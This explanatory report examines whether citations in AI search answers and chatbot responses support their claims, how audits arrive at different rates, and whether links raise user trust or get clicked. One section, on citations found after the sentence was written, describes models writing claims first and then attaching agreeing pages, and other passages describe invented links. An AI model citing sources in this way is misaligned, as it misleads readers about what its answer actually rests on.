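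Legal research has a further difficulty, because a report can cite a real law and describe it correctly but apply it to a situation that it doesn't cover. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, therefore give every citation in a Chinese legal report three scores: E for whether the source exists, F for whether the report describes it faithfully, and A for whether it applies to the claim. They multiply the scores and average over all N citations:

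trust = (1/N) × Σ E × F × A

Because the trust score uses multiplication, an invented court case scores zero however well it would have fitted the argument. Seven systems wrote reports on 72 legal questions and scored between 0.72 and 0.91. Farui, a legal product from Alibaba, scored highest, but its reports contained hardly any evidence and scored 0.03 out of 1 on a separate measure of how much legal authority a report provides. A report with no citations would have received a perfect trust score. This is the precision and recall problem again, and a good reason to distrust a company that advertises only one of the two.

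Li and colleagues also gave one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, a tool for searching laws and court cases. The number of cases it cited across all its reports rose from 4 to 146, and its score for legal authority rose from 0.32 to 0.49, but its trust score fell from 0.77 to 0.74. As with Onweller and colleagues' agents, searching more made the output look better sourced without making the citations more reliable, though the drop here was small.

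### News

In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review. They gave eight AI search tools passages from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose passages for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still got more than 60% of the 1,600 answers wrong, according to eWeek, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

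eWeek described these as incorrect or misleading citations, and other writers have quoted the 60% as the rate at which AI citations fail. But the tools had no claim to support. They had to recognise an article from an excerpt, and they had to get several details right. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) explains that only an answer with all four details right counted as completely correct. The test does show that the tools invented links and often sent readers to copies of an article on other sites, including when the publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. All eight tools have changed their models since.

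For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and journalists judged each answer as a whole. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31% (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU (2025) attributed largely to poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than those of a BBC study earlier that year. The EBU doesn't seem to have published another round in 2026, so these figures describe assistants as they were more than a year ago.

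### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Systems and date | Unit counted | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four AI search engines, early 2023 | Sentences; citations | 51.5%; 74.5% |
| Oumi | Google AI Overviews, February 2026 | Claims, against the linked passages | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Claims, against all cited pages | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, September 2026 | Health statements that carry a citation | 57% |
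| Onweller and colleagues | 11 leading models as research agents, 2026 | Pairs of a sentence and a citation | 39–77% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Three models as biomedical agents, 2026 | Citations to real papers | 37% fully, 84% at least partly |

Three of these rows cover the same Google product within eight months and range from 57% to 89%. Google changes the product often, but the methods differ enough to explain much of the spread.

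The text that the judge reads probably matters most. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, and the typical overview cited eight pages. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to the statement, and Oumi looked only at the linked passage. A reader checking one sentence will usually click the link beside it, so Xu and colleagues' 89% overestimates how often that reader would find support.

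The questions also differ. More than a third of the overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample were about sports, and only 74 of the 7,583 were about health. Agnoli and colleagues used detailed medical questions averaging 44 words, and they suggest that harder questions could explain their lower rate. But before correction, support fell only from 52.2% to 46.3% as questions became more complex, and the main results held when they kept only the shorter questions. Difficulty can therefore explain only a small part of a gap of more than 30 points.

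A stricter standard changes the failure rate less in Xu and colleagues' study than in *OpenBioRQ*. Counting "vague" claims as failures would raise their rate from 11.0% to 15.4%.

The reported rate of support can differ greatly depending on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with five claims is then fully supported 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and one with ten claims 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). This is how Oumi could report both that two thirds of claims had support and that more than half of the correct overviews lacked full support. A journalist who compares one study's rate per answer with another's rate per claim can mistake this difference in counting for a real change.

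Many researchers test AI systems through an API, the connection that software developers use, and the answers can differ from what people see in an app. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compares the two on 1,140 mental-health prompts. The apps gave 14.0 citations per response and the APIs 9.4. Through the API, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only half of its requests and cited 31 websites in total, while the ChatGPT app cited 641 for the English questions alone. Tests that use an API or agents built by researchers may therefore be poor guides to the consumer product with the same brand name.

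### When the page supports the claim and the claim is wrong

The judges in every audit above checked whether the cited page supported the claim, not whether the claim was true. They would have counted a citation as a success if an answer repeated the myth that goldfish forget everything after three seconds and cited a page that said the same.

Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade each overview against criteria that doctors had written for the question. The correlation between these grades and the share of supported statements was 0.01. Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The presence of citations therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it gave the reader almost no information about how good the overview was. However, these comparisons are between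 whole overviews, and the grades depended heavily on what an overview left out, so the supported statements within an overview may still have been true more often than the unsupported ones.

Some cited sources are deliberately misleading. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported one such case in July. Chatbots don't always repeat such material, though. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions built on foreign propaganda, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) reports that the chatbots challenged the false stories more often than the search engines did.

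Studies disagree about the quality of cited sources. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a finding by Vykopal and colleagues that between 71.4% and 86.3% of cited sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in Google's overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited health pages were slightly worse than the top five results. Xu and colleagues rated whole websites, using scores developed for news, and had no score for about 40% of the cited pages, many of them on social media, so their result may overstate the credibility of Google's sources. They also found that a source's quality was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim.

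### Sources that another AI wrote

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, estimated how many of the pages cited in AI answers were AI-generated. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could read the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, which estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Pangram classified 3,056 pages, or about 16%, as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

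The true share is probably higher. In a trial on 400 texts, half by people and half by AI, Pangram made no mistakes. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the real figure would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because AI may not have written all 105 articles, and health pages may be easier or harder to classify than news.

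In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, health has the highest rate of AI-generated sources, at 16.3% of cited pages, compared with 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. They nevertheless name the environment as the topic with the most. These rates too are underestimates, because the denominator includes cited pages that the researchers couldn't read.

An AI-written page may not be independent evidence, even if it is accurate. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate. If one language model writes an article containing a common error and another later cites the article for the same error, the answer and the source agree, but both may reflect the same mistake in similar training data. The second model would still score perfectly on citation precision. Readers would also struggle to notice that the source was AI-written, since Allaham and Diakopoulos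 looked through 200 of the flagged pages and found none that disclosed the use of AI.

### Citations found after the sentence was written

A citation can be unfaithful even when the page supports the claim, because the model may have written the claim first and found the page afterwards. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for this inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, they found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A link is therefore not evidence that the model used the page. Outsiders can rarely inspect commercial products this way, and what those products display is an incomplete guide to the pages they used. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites work by Strauss and colleagues that separates the pages an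 assistant apparently visited from the pages it cited.

Unfaithful citations would help explain why support and accuracy were unrelated in the health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write much of an overview from its training and add citations to match. They also suggest that the cited pages may be outdated or may not reflect medical consensus. Their data can't show which explanation is right. One way to find out would be to ask Gemini the same questions with and without web access. If the advice stayed the same, the pages probably hadn't shaped it.

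How a model finds a supporting page affects how much evidence the link provides, even though the reader can check the page either way. Suppose a model wrongly remembers that a drug is safe in pregnancy. If it searches first, it may find 19 pages that warn against the drug and one that calls it safe, and it should then change its answer. If it writes the answer first and looks for a page that agrees, it will cite the one that calls the drug safe. On a web large enough to contain a page in favour of almost anything, such a search can succeed for false claims nearly as often as for true ones, and the link then provides very little evidence that the claim is true.

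Still, adding links afterwards has some advantages. Saxena and colleagues (2025), cited by Onweller and colleagues, compared citations made during writing with citations added later and found a consistent trade-off between how much of the text is cited and how often the citations are correct. A company that wants fewer uncited sentences may reasonably accept some loss of citation accuracy.

### Different sources each time

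The same question can also bring up different sources a few minutes later. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent 200 questions on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT once a day for nine days. He measured how similar the cited websites were with the Jaccard index:

overlap = websites cited in both answers ÷ websites cited in either answer

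The median overlap between the websites cited in two answers to the same question was about 0.3 for Gemini, between 0.33 and 0.40 for SearchGPT, and 0.5 for Perplexity. Overlap is the number of websites the two answers share divided by the number of different websites they cite in total, so two answers that each cite four websites and share two have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. Two SearchGPT answers had no website in common 6% to 9% of the time, and Gemini almost never cited the same set of websites twice. These figures understate how much the citations changed, because two different pages on one website counted as a match.

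Changes to the web explain little of this variation. Sielinski repeated the running-gear questions every ten minutes for about four hours, too short a time for many pages to change, and the citations still varied. He also compared the cited pages' text between runs and found most of it unchanged. Sielinski has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for IQRush, which measures how often AI answers cite particular brands. Shopping questions may also draw on a wider pool of interchangeable pages than medical questions do.

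Ouyang and Narechania found steady reference counts for ChatGPT, which is compatible with this much turnover. Low overlap doesn't prove that any of the citations are bad, since a dozen reliable pages may all give the boiling point of water. It is more of a problem when the pages disagree, as when a reader who asks about a supplement gets a link to a hospital one day and to a shop that sells the supplement the next.

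It also limits what any single audit can establish. Most of the researchers above collected one answer to each question, so they checked only one of the sets of sources that the question might produce. These chance differences should largely average out over thousands of questions, but they still matter to someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is well sourced, because the next person to ask the question may see the same claim with different links.

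## Whether a citation raises trust even when it supports nothing

Many links in AI answers lead to pages that don't support the claim, and a reader who never opens them can't tell which ones. If links raise trust whether or not they support the claim, some of that trust is misplaced. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments run in the spring of 2024, and the researchers described both results a little more strongly than their data allow.

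### Random links under people's own questions

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant asked ten questions on any subject. GPT-4 answered each in at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 (lowest) to 10. Answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations were small numerals, and participants saw a source's web address only if they hovered over its numeral.

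After GPT-4 had written each answer, Ding and colleagues ran it through Google and used the addresses of the top results as citations. For some participants, they swapped these for addresses found for other people's questions, so the citations could be on an unrelated subject. The unswapped citations, which they called valid, were at least on a related subject, but nobody checked that they supported the answer.

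Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17. Ding and colleagues had expected five citations to do better than one, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The gain from having any citation was about as large as the gap in trust between factual questions and other questions. Part of that gain may have come from a delay, because the search made cited answers appear slightly later, and a short wait can make an answer seem more considered.

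Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". The sentence also appears in the version presented at an AI conference, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). Their analysis gives it less support than a reader would expect. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, they estimate that valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points and that random ones did 0.268 points worse than valid ones. The rise from random citations is what remains:

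0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points

The paper doesn't report a test of whether 0.126 differs from zero. The number of ratings in each group suggests a standard error of about 0.1, so the result could easily be due to chance.

The study's only direct comparison of random citations with no citations is limited to answers whose citations people had inspected. Those answers had an average rating of 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations (p = 0.38). This is no evidence that random citations raise trust, but the test is poor because people who inspected citations tended to give lower ratings in general. It compares answers that people already doubted with a group that includes answers nobody doubted.

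Much of the 0.268-point gap between random and valid citations is probably a chance difference between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones. Anyone who didn't hover over a citation saw the same numerals in both conditions, and participants hovered for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. Ratings of those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the average by 0.268, but the inspected answers with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points less than cited answers as a whole. Lasting disappointment doesn't explain the gap either, because people who had inspected a random citation didn't rate the next few answers any lower.

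If so, the abstract may be right about people who don't check their citations. They couldn't know that their citations were random, so the numerals should have had the same effect on them as numerals for valid citations.

### The same text with and without references

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment all read different answers, whereas Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed the same nine answers to 4,927 US adults. The answers came from Google's AI search feature, one for each of nine questions, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group of 814 people saw only the text, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Other groups saw different additions, such as coloured highlighting of uncertain statements, which lowered trust.

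Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a 7-point scale. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five to measure trust. References raised this average by 0.091 points and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121. Both effects are small. The increase in trust was about 1.5% of the six points between the ends of the scale, compared with about 4% for valid citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

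The evidence for the effect is also weaker than the reported standard error suggests. Li and Aral give a standard error of 0.020, which would make 0.091 almost impossible to get by chance. But each person rated nine answers, and a trusting person tends to rate all nine highly, so nine ratings from one person contain less information than nine from different people. Li and Aral also ran a test that accounts for this, shuffling the participants' group assignments 500 times and counting how often a difference as large as the real one appeared. It appeared 3.0% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing. Both figures are not far below the usual 5% threshold, and they imply a standard error about twice as large as the reported one.

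Ding and colleagues' published code also treats ten ratings from one person as independent. If their standard errors should be doubled too, the effect of valid citations would still be barely statistically significant, at 2.2 standard errors, but the difference between random and valid citations would not be significant, at 1.5.

Li and Aral then replaced one link with a faulty one in some of the answers shown to each person in the reference group. Ratings of those answers were 0.021 points lower, with a standard error of 0.014, so the faulty link made no detectable difference. They conclude that references raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated".

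This test was weaker than that phrase suggests. Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer. They used seven of the nine questions, and each person saw a faulty link in three of those seven. In five of the answers the replacement was a broken link, and in two it was a working link to an irrelevant page. Either way, only someone who clicked on that link could discover the fault. So the experiment shows that people don't notice one bad link among good ones. Li and Aral never compared an answer whose links were all bad with an answer that had no links, and their conclusion depends on that comparison.

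They left out the other two questions because Google's answers and references were already faulty. The answer about fighting inflation, for example, included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still raised trust in that answer by a statistically significant amount. References didn't significantly raise trust in the other faulty answer, about vaccines, or in five of the seven sound ones, and a single answer can't establish a pattern.

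### Right answers and wrong ones

Neither experiment was designed to measure how well people tell true answers from false ones. Ding and colleagues didn't grade GPT-4's answers, and Li and Aral didn't create true and false versions of their answers. The rise in trust in each experiment could therefore be calibration or inflation.

Readers can reasonably trust a cited answer more without opening the link if correct answers carry links more often than wrong ones. But in the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues audited, a citation did not indicate a better answer.

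In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues varied whether a chatbot's answer was right. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was wrong in half of the versions. The wrong plant advice was to water a snake plant every day, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw small source icons under the answer, some saw a label or percentage showing the chatbot's confidence, and some saw nothing extra.

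People rated the right answers at 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. Source icons produced slightly higher accuracy ratings than some of the confidence displays, but the differences weren't significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Source icons also didn't significantly raise trust compared with no indicator. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the displays no longer made a detectable difference to trust.

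This is the closest to a failed replication, but it doesn't refute the earlier results. Only about 1,000 people saw either source icons alone or nothing extra, and each rated a single answer, so an effect as small as Li and Aral's would probably have gone undetected. The icons were also part of a picture, so nobody could click on them. Warren and colleagues compared the displays using averages over right and wrong answers, so their tests don't show whether the icons' effect differed between the two.

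### Votes between two answers

A larger body of evidence comes from websites where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. They analysed them with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one competitor beats another:

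P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βx))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two models, x is the standardized difference between their answers on some feature, and β is how much that feature affects votes. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and one answer is ahead on citations by one standardized unit, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%.

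To find out whether support mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and classify the citations as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Both correspond to about a 57% chance of winning, so an irrelevant citation was associated with almost as many extra votes as a supporting one. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

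These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Models that cite more pages may also write more thorough answers, and people may have voted for the thoroughness. Someone can also vote for one of two answers without believing it, for example because it offers more to read.

*SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on its site, which covers questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. The number of citations had less influence on them than in Miroyan and colleagues' data. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations. They also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

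People who vote on scientific answers are probably more used to reading references than the general public. The faults were also easier to see, because a reader can spot a citation missing from the reference list without leaving the page, whereas Li and Aral's participants had to click on the right link to find anything wrong.

In a workshop paper, Sohn (2025) treats the presence of a citation and its relevance as separate influences on trust. This distinction helps make sense of the conflicting results. A citation's presence can affect everyone who sees the answer, while its relevance can affect only readers who find out whether the source is relevant. If few do, bad citations will raise trust about as much as good ones in an experiment, even if every reader would object to a bad citation they noticed.

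Showing readers the evidence behind an answer can lower their trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for questions about research papers that splits an answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the papers. People trusted the model less after using this interface than after using ordinary citations, though they didn't change how much they relied on the answers. A claim-by-claim breakdown can reveal that some of the evidence implied by a citation number is missing.

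### Why a citation might raise trust

Ding and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's term for people's tendency to follow what others do or approve of. A citation suggests that somebody outside the AI stands behind the answer. The simplest version of this theory predicts that five backers would impress people more than one, but in this experiment they didn't. Ding and colleagues suggest that one well-chosen source may be enough. People also may not have seen five numbered citations as five backers, since most never found out whose pages they were.

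Li and Aral tested a more direct kind of social proof. They put a line under some answers giving the percentage of users who had found the information helpful. Trust was 0.213 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. So people respond to what others think of an answer, and more strongly than to references, but that doesn't show that they see a reference as an endorsement.

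The second explanation draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. Ding and colleagues infer that a citation reassures people by letting them check the answer, even if they never do, and that checking shows a lack of trust. Participants who inspected citations did give lower ratings. The abstract reports "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", which sounds as though checking caused the decrease. But people may have checked because they already had doubts. Each participant rated each answer only once, after any checking, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

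The theory also doesn't easily account for people who don't check an answer because they don't care about it. Someone who asks an idle question for a paid study has little reason to check the answer, whether or not they trust it.

Li and Aral write that references give an answer a "veneer of rigor", an appearance of careful work that people respond to. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Li and Aral found larger effects among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. This fits the idea that appearance matters more when readers are less able to judge the content, but it would fit social proof about as well.

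Another of Li and Aral's results limits this explanation. They gave one group an introduction, adapted from Google's own, that described the AI answers as supported by high-quality web results but also mentioned some of the system's weaknesses. Trust didn't change. A general assurance of rigor apparently raises trust less than a visible mark on the answer itself.

A more charitable possible explanation is that people have learned from newspapers, encyclopaedias and school essays that writers who give sources tend to be more careful than writers who don't. They would then be right to treat a link as evidence, but they would give it as much weight as a citation from a human author, who has usually read the source. A language model may have written the sentence first and found the page afterwards.

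Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the citation at a time:

| Change to the citation | Social proof | Ability to check | Veneer of rigor | Learned evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals that nobody can open | Little effect | No effect | Full effect | Some effect |
| Names of respected organisations, without links | Large effect | Little effect | Some effect | Some effect |
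| Working links to unknown websites | Little effect | Full effect | Full effect | Some effect |
| A notice that most links under these answers don't support them | Smaller effect | Little change | Little change | Much smaller effect |

Existing experiments fill in only a small part of this table. Warren and colleagues tested icons that nobody could open and found no detectable rise in trust over no indicator, which is slight evidence against the veneer. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters favoured answers that cited community blogs and social media and disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia, the opposite of what the sources' reputations would predict. Miroyan and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia's articles were often too broad or too old for the question, in which case those voters were judging relevance, not prestige.

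The last row of the table may be the most useful to test, because a company could print a notice saying how often its links fail. If people treat links as evidence, the notice should bring their trust closer to the right level. If they are responding to the look of the page, it will do little, and the company would have to change the links themselves. The experiment would need both true and false claims to measure how well people tell them apart.

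## Whether people open the links

Estimates of how often people open the links in AI answers range from about 1% to more than 40%, largely because researchers count different things.

### What browsing records show

The best evidence on behaviour comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. Pew followed 900 US adults who had installed an app that recorded every web address they visited during March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, they clicked a link in it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on another 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

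The summaries may not have caused all of that difference. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a question may want a single fact, while someone who types one word is often looking for a particular website.

The app recorded the addresses people visited but not what was on their screens, so Pew had to infer which clicks were on the summary. In April it ran every search again and counted a click on the summary if the person's next address matched one of the first three links in the new summary. This could overcount clicks, because Pew credited the summary with any click on a link that also appeared in the ordinary results. But the method misses clicks on a fourth or fifth link. It also misses clicks on links that had disappeared by April, which may be common given how much AI citations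 change between runs. The true rate could therefore be somewhat above 1%.

These records can't show why somebody clicked. A person who opens a cited page to buy running shoes counts the same as one who looks for the sentence that supports the answer, so people must check answers through these links less often than they click them. The data also predate the extra links Google added beside the text in 2026. More people now see the summaries, too. In December 2026, 77% of US adults said they came across them at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

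### Higher rates under observation

People seem to click more when researchers are watching. The 12 students who tried nine assistants for Ouyang and Narechania clicked at most about 12% of the time, and Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over links in 9.8% of the answers that had citations. In a test described in The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*, 69 Americans each did eight Google searches, six of which produced an AI Overview, while software recorded their screens and they talked through what they were doing. The click rate for links inside the overview was 7.4% on desktop computers and 19% on phones.

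Those two percentages exactly match 2 of the 27 desktop users and 8 of the 42 phone users, so they may count people who clicked at least once rather than searches that led to a click. If each of those people clicked once in six searches, the rates per search would be 1.2% and 3.2%, close to Pew's. This is a guess, and the test is weak evidence because it first appeared in a marketing newsletter. People who have to explain their actions aloud to a researcher also probably behave more carefully than they would at home.

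### What people say they do

In June and July 2025, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. Among those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Press Gazette reported a figure of 42% from the same research, which refers to 42% of respondents who use chatbots for news. Only 9% of all respondents do, and 42% of 9% is about 4%, so the two figures are consistent.

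Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of the British public for the Association of Online Publishers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-like version of search. These figures measure what people said they would do, and they cover only links to media sites. The association represents publishers, who lose money when readers don't click, so it has an interest in the result.

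| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to Google pages with an AI summary | 1% led to a click on a summary link |
| The Decoder | Recorded searches, or possibly people, in a test | 7.4% on desktop, 19% on phones |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People who had seen an AI search answer that week | 33% say they always or often click |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Everyone surveyed, including people who don't use chatbots for news | 4% say they always or often click |
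| Press Gazette, same survey | People who use chatbots for news | 42% say they always or often click |
| Reeves | British ChatGPT users | 26% say they would click a media link |

### Why people report more clicks than they make

Part of the gap exists because one figure is a share of people and the other is a share of visits. If 100 people each see 100 summaries and 33 of them each open one link, then 33% of people have clicked, but only 0.33% of visits led to a click.

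This can't explain everything, because the Reuters Institute asked how often people click. If the 33% who said "always" or "often" opened a link from only one summary in ten, and nobody else ever did, the overall rate would be 3.3%, assuming everyone sees the same number of summaries. That is more than three times Pew's rate. The Reuters Institute describes its results as broadly in line with browsing data, which is hard to accept unless "often" means about one time in thirty.

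Some respondents are probably misremembering what they did or giving answers that make them look better. Amy Ross Arguedas, a researcher at the Reuters Institute, acknowledges both possibilities in the institute's *Our podcast* (2026). A click takes a second and is easy to forget, and few people like to tell a researcher that they believe whatever appears at the top of the page.

People also check answers without using the links. One respondent to the 2025 survey wrote that they had "checked the responses from another source" after reading the AI's version. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that Americans often use search engines to find out whether a news story is true. In Pew's records, such a check would look like another search or a visit to another site. About two thirds of all searches ended in one of those ways, but nobody knows how many of them were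 checks. Checking elsewhere can be better than opening the link, because an independent page gives separate evidence about whether the claim is true, while the cited page may only repeat it. But this doesn't justify the survey answers, since the question was about links in the AI answer itself.

People often click for reasons other than verification. Among people who click through from chatbots, 51% said they wanted more detail. The Decoder reports that 44% wanted to verify facts and 43% wanted to check the source, higher shares than among people who click through from search engines or social media. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people used links mainly to catch errors, those who distrust the answers should click more. The Reuters Institute suggests that people use links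 to read further, or that those who click come to trust the answers because the pages match them. Distrustful people may also skip the AI answer and go to the ordinary results below it.

Ipsos found a different pattern when it asked about trust in the source. About a third of users felt no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and about as many felt no need if they completely trusted it. Reeves says a trusted publisher's name satisfies the second group that the answer is sound, though the name doesn't show that the AI has represented the page correctly.

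The same survey suggests people check less as they get used to a product. About a quarter of monthly users of AI Mode finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves attributes the difference to complacency, but people who find the answers good enough may use AI Mode more often.

### Questioning the assistant instead

A reader can also question an answer by replying to it. For *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, published in November 2026, Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to give to researchers.

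A language model sorted the users' messages into four groups. Suppose the assistant said the pool closes at eight. "What's your source?" is checking, because the user asks for support without offering another answer. "The website says six" is challenging. "How do I get there?" is accepting, because the user continues without visible doubt. The fourth group holds messages that don't engage with a checkable claim. Biswas and Lin call checking and challenging together "scrutiny". A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's checking labels and 92% of its challenging labels, but nobody measured how many such messages the model missed.

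Users scrutinised 28.7% of the answers in the 368,644 pairs where they engaged with a checkable claim. That is far higher than the 1% in Pew's records, but the sample leaves out everyone who read an answer and left without replying. Much of the scrutiny was disagreement rather than a request for evidence. After a user had accepted one answer, the next message was a challenge 10.1% of the time and a check 8.2% of the time. Users who ask "Are you sure?" are also relying on the system that may have made the mistake. The records don't include clicks, so a user who opened the source and was satisfied counts as accepting the answer.

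Biswas and Lin examined which features of an answer went with users checking or challenging it rather than accepting it. When the assistant refused part of a request, the ratio of checking to accepting was 83% higher, and that of challenging to accepting was 109% higher. The two ratios were 47% and 67% higher when the answer included disclaimers, but only 10% and 4% higher when it expressed uncertainty. In technical conversations, uncertainty went with 8% more checking but 14% less challenging, perhaps because users have less to dispute when the assistant has already admitted doubt.

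Answers containing a web address also drew more scrutiny, with ratios 73% higher for checking and 86% higher for challenging. This is only weak evidence against the theory that links reassure people, because the increases were much smaller within ShareChat alone, at 15% and 29%, and the 15% increase in checking could be due to chance. People may also ask for links, or get them, when they already care about being right. Only 1.33% of the answers in the records contained a web address, while 31.9% used language that invoked research, experts or some other authority. The true gap is probably smaller, since the language detector made mistakes and the saved conversations don't preserve every link that users saw.

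The subject of the conversation predicted users' reactions better than these features did, though neither predicted them well. Scrutiny was also very uneven, and in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These highly sceptical conversations made up 14.0% of those about technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. A likely reason for the difference is that technical errors become obvious in use. If code from an assistant crashes, the user has grounds to object without opening a source.

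### When a check is worth its cost

Many unopened links are probably harmless, because nobody should spend two minutes confirming the release year of a film they don't plan to watch. A simple rule is to open the source when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a reader is about to spend $20 on a ticket that will be useless if the answer is wrong. A check takes two minutes, which the reader values at $0.50. If the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $1 and the check is worthwhile. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $0.20 and the reader should just buy the ticket. The break-even point is 0.50/20, or 2.5%.

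The rule assumes that the source will reveal the error, but a cited page sometimes contains the same mistake. If d is the chance that opening the source would expose an error, the condition becomes

p × d × L > c

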